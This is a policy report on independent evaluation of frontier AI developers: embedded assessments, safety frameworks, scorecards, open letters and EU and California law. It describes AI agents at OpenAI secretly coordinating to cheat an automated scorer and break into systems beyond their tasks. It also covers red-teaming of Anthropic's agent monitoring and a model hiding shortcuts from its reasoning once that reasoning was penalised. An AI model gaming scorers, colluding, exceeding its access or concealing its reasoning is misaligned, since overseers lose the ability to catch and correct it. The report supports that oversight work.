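The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer was small. In March 2026, METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions. He then wrote a 26-page report for the company, and some of METR's staff saw a redacted version.

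Rein found several new weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some of them, including one bug within 24 hours. The link between finding and fix is clearer here than in any of the retraining cases above, though Anthropic repaired the software around the model, not the model itself. Rein suspected that the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic weaknesses, but still expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, while missing others. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

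Much of the reassurance came from how little the models knew. Rein showed them 32 ideas for getting past Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were good. The best model scored 59%, while a human specialist scored about 90% on a random 12 of the questions. The model's 19 right answers were three more than guessing would average, which is hardly evidence of any ability. But Rein also warned that agents familiar with all the relevant code could probably get away with serious attacks if they were misaligned. A later model might know much more, and then that reassurance would no longer hold.

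Rein had time for only part of the monitoring system. METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the right person sees it in time. The two organisations had only tentative plans for a second visit.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice.

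The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed.

The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for a way to cheat the automatic scoring, which led to the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

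The team had better data on its third visit. On the first two, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates of the earlier ones, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit.

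The team's access still had limits. It couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and it had to ask OpenAI for data instead of fetching it directly from the company's systems. The team's three members couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. They handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models in the attack. It made errors that took the team a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

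The narrow scope is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether this could happen again. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were any good. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to test what happens when a developer leaves out parts of that data. Nobody did either in this case.

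### What an agreement has to settle

Both visits were improvised to some extent, and GovAI has tried to set out what the parties should decide beforehand.

| Question | Main options | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can reach; the model's alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
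| Duration | A fixed period, as long as the work takes, or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous work isn't possible, scheduled reviews plus extra ones after serious events |
| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all of them before the work starts |

Combining sources of information is useful because each can expose gaps in the others. Suppose an incident log shows that a monitor raised an alarm within a minute. An evaluator with only the log would rate the company highly. But an engineer might mention that nobody reads those alarms at weekends, and a live test on a Saturday would show whether that is still true.

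A fixed period is easier to plan but can force evaluators to stop while they still have open questions. If OpenAI had held the Hugging Face team to two days, the team's report would have rested on far fewer transcripts. A permanent team avoids this problem and can check months later that a fix still works. But it may become too friendly with its hosts, so GovAI suggests that colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings. Permanent teams are also hard to staff because few organisations can do this work, and anyone they post to a developer has less time for testing models before release.

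A company that picks the date of an evaluation may invite evaluators when it expects good results. Surprise visits are normal in food hygiene and nuclear inspection. They would be awkward at AI companies, which may first have to vet the visitors, find them laptops and arrange supervision. Surprise visits make much more sense as an addition to a standing arrangement than as a substitute for one.

GovAI's most important proposal on terms is probably that companies should give evaluators whatever they ask for by default. A company could refuse only for a specific reason, which it would have to tell the evaluators. GovAI also suggests writing a safe harbour into the contract, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't lead evaluators to test less or soften their conclusions.

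### The September pledges and Anthropic's first steps

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised employee-level access at OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and OpenAI also made a vaguer commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

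Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and office space. Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings.

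Within three weeks, METR had publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR reached this view after reading a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other non-public data. Outsiders normally can't examine a company's judgement about its own threshold, so this is a real gain from deeper access.

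Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more frustrating that nobody else can try interpreting it.

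### OpenAI's four agreements

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles describing what it wanted from outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. OpenAI then announced its agreements with assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

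| Evaluator | What it will examine | Agreed extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside OpenAI, mainly to help its own staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed | One very large training run first; a test of monitoring may follow |
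| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

Some of the access is new. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will be able to use at least one internal-only model, read raw reasoning, and see non-public tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. METR may set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four places to look for subversion: the incentives in training, the results of tests, use inside the company, and the models' reasoning.

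In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz read as a retreat. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

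The critics are right that this is not employee-level access, as Transluce itself says. Its staff can request more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends. GovAI would instead require the company to justify each refusal. An employee investigating a suspicious result can usually ask the team responsible, but an evaluator who has to apply for access first may not know enough to request the right thing.

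OpenAI may still keep its promise, and the November agreements may turn out to be a slow start. Short pilots are a sensible way to begin something few people have tried, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

### Apollo's complaint

The first public dispute arose in less than three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo was accusing OpenAI of narrowing the project. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI now considered the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

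If Meinke is right, Apollo has lost most of the project, because a slice of one model's training would cover only a fraction of the four areas it had planned to examine. EconoTimes also cites researchers at an organisation called Nightingale, who said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI's November announcement gives Apollo's side some support. For the first stage alone, the company had promised selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, which is more than one part of one model's training. But the word "selected" doesn't specify how much, and the announcement describes two stages, so the two sides may be arguing about what belongs in the first. The public statements don't settle the dispute, but they do show the weakness of a scope that the company can interpret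 by itself once the evaluators have arrived.

### Is access enough?

Even if OpenAI gave Apollo all the access it wanted, the assessment could still be poor; as Brookings puts it, access is not evidence. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The two early visits mostly support this. At OpenAI, the investigators had more transcripts than they could read and had to rely on a model they didn't fully trust. At Anthropic, one person who knew what to look for found real weaknesses in three weeks. Ranking the visits by the number of desks or laptops would have put them in the wrong order. A company could also invite a weak evaluator, show it a great deal and then advertise the visit as proof of safety.

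Still, the objection is a better reason to expect more of evaluators than to restrict their access. However skilled they were, Rein could not have tested Anthropic's live systems properly without working on them, and METR could not have questioned the company's judgement about its threshold without private data.

Repeatability is harder to fix, because another team can't simply repeat an embedded team's work on confidential systems, and the systems may have changed by the time anyone gets permission to try. Evaluators can partly address this by turning what they learn inside the company into tests that outsiders can run. UK AISI did this after the Mythos 5 incident, and the same could work for faults that embedded teams find in a model's behaviour. It would work less well for a company's monitoring, because a public test of its weak points would also show attackers where they are.

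## Do published proposals, scorecards and open letters change company practice?

Think tanks can propose rules, campaigners can grade AI companies and employees can sign open letters without the companies' permission, but the companies don't have to respond. The most successful idea to spread this way is the safety framework, which an evaluator proposed in 2023 and at least twelve companies have since adopted in some form.

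### Where safety frameworks came from

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state in advance how dangerous a model it could handle with its current protections, and at what point it would stop. METR said the policy should name the capabilities that mark this limit, the protections needed below it, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer should also be ready to pause if a model passed the limit before better protections were in place, and should let outsiders check that it was following the policy.

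METR gave the example of a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model. If it couldn't keep users from getting the help, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as well as possible and build no more models like it until its security improved.

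Part of the appeal was political, because people who fear AI and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that applies only when tests find something dangerous. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short. A month after publishing its post, METR edited it because some readers worried that it would seem to offer these policies as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post appeared. In the announcement, Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for originating the framework that "inspired our approach". The outside research is therefore a documented cause of the policy. But METR had been consulting companies before it published anything, and Anthropic also thanked it for help with designing tests. The idea reached Anthropic through conversation, so this case gives little reason to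 expect that publishing alone would have the same effect.

The 2023 proposal also spread through people who had worked on it. METR credited Holden Karnofsky with helping to frame it, and he later led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund also say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Twenty companies eventually joined the Seoul summit promises to publish such frameworks. But METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, the same number as in March, so adoption seems to have stalled before laws began to require frameworks from some developers.

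### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison lists nine elements that the frameworks share to varying degrees. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to copy the model.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
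| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they might change their frameworks, but only eight said when they would stop building a model. METR counted only whether an element was present, so a company can get credit for oversight by saying it intends to arrange some.

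Researchers got bleaker results when they scored twelve frameworks for quality, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These industries have had decades of practice, so low scores from AI companies aren't surprising. A fairer yardstick is a hypothetical company that copies the best practices found among its peers, which would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word, and a framework made of such commitments can't put much pressure on the company that wrote it.

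In 2023, METR predicted that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that better policies would result. Outsiders did compare them, but the largest companies have since weakened the readiness to pause, the part METR's proposal depended on most.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and when a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter level before going further.

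The policy did change what the company built. Its third level, ASL-3, mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says that, to comply, it developed increasingly accurate filters for users' requests and models' answers. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Together with the thanks to ARC Evals, this documents a chain from an outside proposal to a company rule to a working safeguard. The evidence for both links comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in showing that its policy worked.

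The policy also made lapses visible. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but it shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by changing the rule it broke.

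Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause and split the policy into what it would do regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry. It also moved protection against theft by hostile states, previously a commitment for more capable models, to the industry recommendations.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one that applies when AI could compress two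 years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic no longer commits to writing the same kind of case when AI reaches the new threshold.

Anthropic may have moved the line because its models were about to reach it. Anthropic says the old design encouraged denial, because a company has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it means expensive safeguards or a pause. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without needing to cross the threshold first.

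#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first reason was that its test results were inconclusive. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

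Anthropic's second reason was that governments had done little, and its third was that no company could meet the highest requirements by itself. It cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead.

That argument was there from the start. METR's proposal allowed a developer to continue if its competitors posed an unacceptable risk, but only after it had exhausted other remedies and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy contained an exception for an "extreme emergency", and its second widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that many people took the promise as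 binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

#### Whether the change was a loss

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They worried mainly that, without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have sent a credible signal. If a leading company stopped work because its own model was too dangerous, governments would find that hard to ignore. A report calling the risk unacceptable would attract much less attention if the company that published it released the model anyway.

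Anthropic did keep all its existing safeguards. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and has promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break.

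They are probably right, though it also means that the original promise offered less protection than the public believed. They also objected that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge whether it had met them. METR's autumn reviews of the Risk Report have since reduced that problem a little.

Outside comments led to one documented revision. After readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0, Anthropic clarified the new research threshold and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic said neither edit changed much. A more substantial revision followed on 29 April, when Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight of the company with the board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Williams and Freund had complained by March that too few circumstances would trigger such a review. The revision partly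 meets their complaint, but Anthropic didn't credit them, so it is unclear whether they influenced it.

### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 news outlets reported on a study that found the leading AI companies had weakened their safety commitments (for example, New England Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The study was the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year.

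The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The experts judged each company against an absolute standard rather than ranking the companies, and they could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

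| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
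| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Each of the nine companies received its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, in this area. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy.

Small changes in the letter grades mean little. The institute rounds down, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven experts had graded every area, three of them raising OpenAI by one notch (0.3 points) in a single area would have been enough:

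3 × 0.3 ÷ 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.02

The gap between OpenAI and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

#### The weakened commitments

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own. METR had counted all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Some of the companies gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that competitors might not stop.

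One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere, and Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use it as an excuse, but the order of events is less clear. OpenAI's second version was already on METR's list in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's rewrite. If the reviewers meant that version, OpenAI wasn't following Anthropic's February rewrite. But Anthropic had widened its own exception for competitors in October 2024, so neither company looks solely responsible.

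Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His view is harsher than Williams and Freund's reading of Anthropic's policy, mainly because he was judging what the companies might do with future models, while Williams and Freund gave weight to the safeguards Anthropic had kept.

#### How far to trust the grades

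Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the institute says it can't verify their claims. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company's result on either indicator could change without its models becoming any safer or more dangerous.

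Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safeguards they need. This argument has some merit for ordinary business uses, but a criminal who downloads the weights is unlikely to add safeguards. It also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

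### Has a grade changed what a company does?

No published evidence shows that a company changed a safety practice because of a grade in the index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited as evidence that more than half the companies had answered it, compared with almost none at the beginning. Answering a survey is only a change in disclosure, though, and companies can stop answering. Five companies took part in December 2025 and five again in summer 2026, but xAI, which had previously answered, dropped out.

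The scorecard most plausibly influenced Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (which still fell to seventh) also updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law is at least as likely to have prompted Meta's change.

The order of events can be misleading, as it is with OpenAI. The index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely. Later that month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it has since widened its monitoring requirements. The recommendation came first, but the break-in is a much more obvious reason for the change.

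There is also some evidence against an effect. Reviewers for earlier editions of the index complained that companies rarely put numbers on their danger thresholds, and the summer 2026 edition repeats the complaint. A company that cared a lot about its grade could have fixed this with fairly little effort, at least on paper. The index may still help employees who are already arguing for better safeguards, or officials who want to know which company is behind, but there might not be public evidence of either use.

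### Keeping models' reasoning readable

In 2025, researchers from many institutions, including Google DeepMind, jointly urged developers to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes catch a plan to cheat. But if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to omit its plans from the reasoning and still carry them out.

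Google said in October 2026 that it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. To explain why, it described a training run in which it had accidentally applied such a penalty. The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's practice therefore matches the recommendation, but no documented evidence shows that the recommendation caused it. Google defended the practice with its own evidence, and it called the penalty an accident, so it presumably already had a rule against such penalties. Google researchers also helped write the recommendation, so the paper may partly describe what they already believed. The effect of advice not to do something is especially hard to trace, because a company that followed the advice looks the same as one that never planned to do it.

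The advice also has critics on the index's panel. One called this kind of monitoring "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method", and another objection was that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. In the earlier cases, reading the reasoning helped Apollo with GPT-5.5 but misled some of Anthropic's monitors about Mythos 5, so a developer could follow the recommendation fully and still miss an attack.

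### "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic had justified dropping its pause by arguing that no company can safely stop alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies raised the same problem with the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

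The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 267 signers were anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early tally of signers by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

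| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it, so "staff pressure" isn't quite the right description. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down, so its supporters didn't have to change anything they were doing. xAI was notably absent from the list.

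The companies' support for the idea also predates the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The Future of Life Institute said that within days of Anthropic, OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing down, and that both companies would stop only if their competitors did too. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter appeared, which may have influenced some signers more than any of the letter's arguments.

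Mowshowitz thinks the letter's wording was skilful because people could sign without deciding whether a slowdown was needed yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it "softpedaling". He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack other companies today or machines that replace people altogether. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it as needed to get so many signatures. That compromise seems reasonable for a letter that asks only for preparation, but an official could accept the letter without grasping how worried many of its signers are.

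Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, said publicly that he had become more optimistic about how the world would handle advanced AI, largely because of the news that day. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei proposed legislation that might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

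These proposals go further than the letter, but there is no documented evidence that it led to them either. Anthropic had backed a pause mechanism in June, before Amodei signed the letter in July, so the letter probably didn't change his mind. It may have made the September call easier by showing him how many people at competing companies agreed. It doesn't seem to have persuaded everyone in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

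## How does research become a legal duty for AI developers?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself, but a company can't change a law on its own. Since 2025, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. American legislators accepted much of what researchers had proposed about publishing information, but they were far more reluctant to require outside checks. Only Illinois has done so, and its audits don't start until 2028.

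### From analysis to a binding rule

An idea usually goes through seven steps before it binds anyone.

| Step | What happens | How researchers can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Defined problem | Somebody shows that a risk exists and that current rules miss it | Studies and test results |
| Proposal | Somebody describes a rule that would reduce the risk | Policy papers, official expert groups |
| Draft text | Lawyers and officials write definitions, duties and penalties | Drafting groups, secondments to government offices |
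| Sponsor | A legislator introduces the bill, or an official body takes charge of the draft | Briefings |
| Amendment | Supporters and opponents bargain over the wording | Consultations, testimony at hearings |
| Adoption | Legislators vote and an executive signs, or an official body approves the text | Very little |
| Enforcement | A regulator or prosecutor checks compliance and punishes breaches | Audits, evaluations, jobs at the regulator |

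Researchers joined the lawmaking process at different stages in different places. The EU asked independent experts to write the text itself. California's governor asked scholars for principles, and legislators turned some of them into clauses. In Illinois, outside experts and advocates mostly testified and suggested amendments.

Testimony can turn AI companies' own safety research into an argument for regulating them. According to CNHI, Scott Wisor, who works on AI policy, told Illinois legislators that three leading developers had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

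The influence of a secondment, in which an institute lends a researcher to a government office, is much harder to trace. The resulting text carries the office's name, and perhaps nobody outside the office knows who suggested a clause.

### Outside scrutiny in the EU Code of Practice

Researchers proposed outside checks on frontier developers well before any law required them. METR included them in its 2023 proposal for safety frameworks, and Longpre's group asked for a safe harbour for independent testers in 2024. Companies accepted the idea, but with qualifications. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic's policy as promising outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as promising them "when available and feasible". A company can usually skip outside testing and still say it has kept a promise worded this way.

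The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it mostly doesn't specify how. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that would fill in the details. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

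According to The Decoder, the Code's first draft, from November 2024, already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties. In the final version, published in July 2025, Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own tests.

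One of the appendix's two exemptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process, or than certain models that were on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or raise materially different risks. A developer's strongest new model will rarely meet these conditions, so the exemption mainly helps with smaller models.

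The other exemption, which could matter more, applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint any. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so a company might search in good faith and find nobody. But it might also find nobody because it offered terms that no good evaluator would accept, and the appendix doesn't set a minimum fee.

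The Code is much stronger on what evaluators get once they are appointed. They should receive adequate information, computing power and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's written reasoning and test the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test. UK AISI and Apollo obtained several of these terms by negotiation in the cases above.

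#### How binding the appendix is

The Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code gives a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must prove its compliance some other way. Appendix 3.5 is therefore part of the easiest way to comply with the Act, although it isn't law itself. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

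The duties in the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them for new models a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

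The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people and changing the Commission's hiring rules. They pointed out that UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well and hiring quickly.

The appendix cites no research, so nobody can show that a particular paper led to it. Researchers who had argued for outside scrutiny brought their ideas into it by helping to write the text, much as METR's ideas had reached Anthropic through conversation in 2023.

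### The California report and SB 53

The process that led to California's law began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to keep the ability to shut them down and to undergo annual outside audits. The same month, Newsom asked three senior scholars to help the state find a workable approach.

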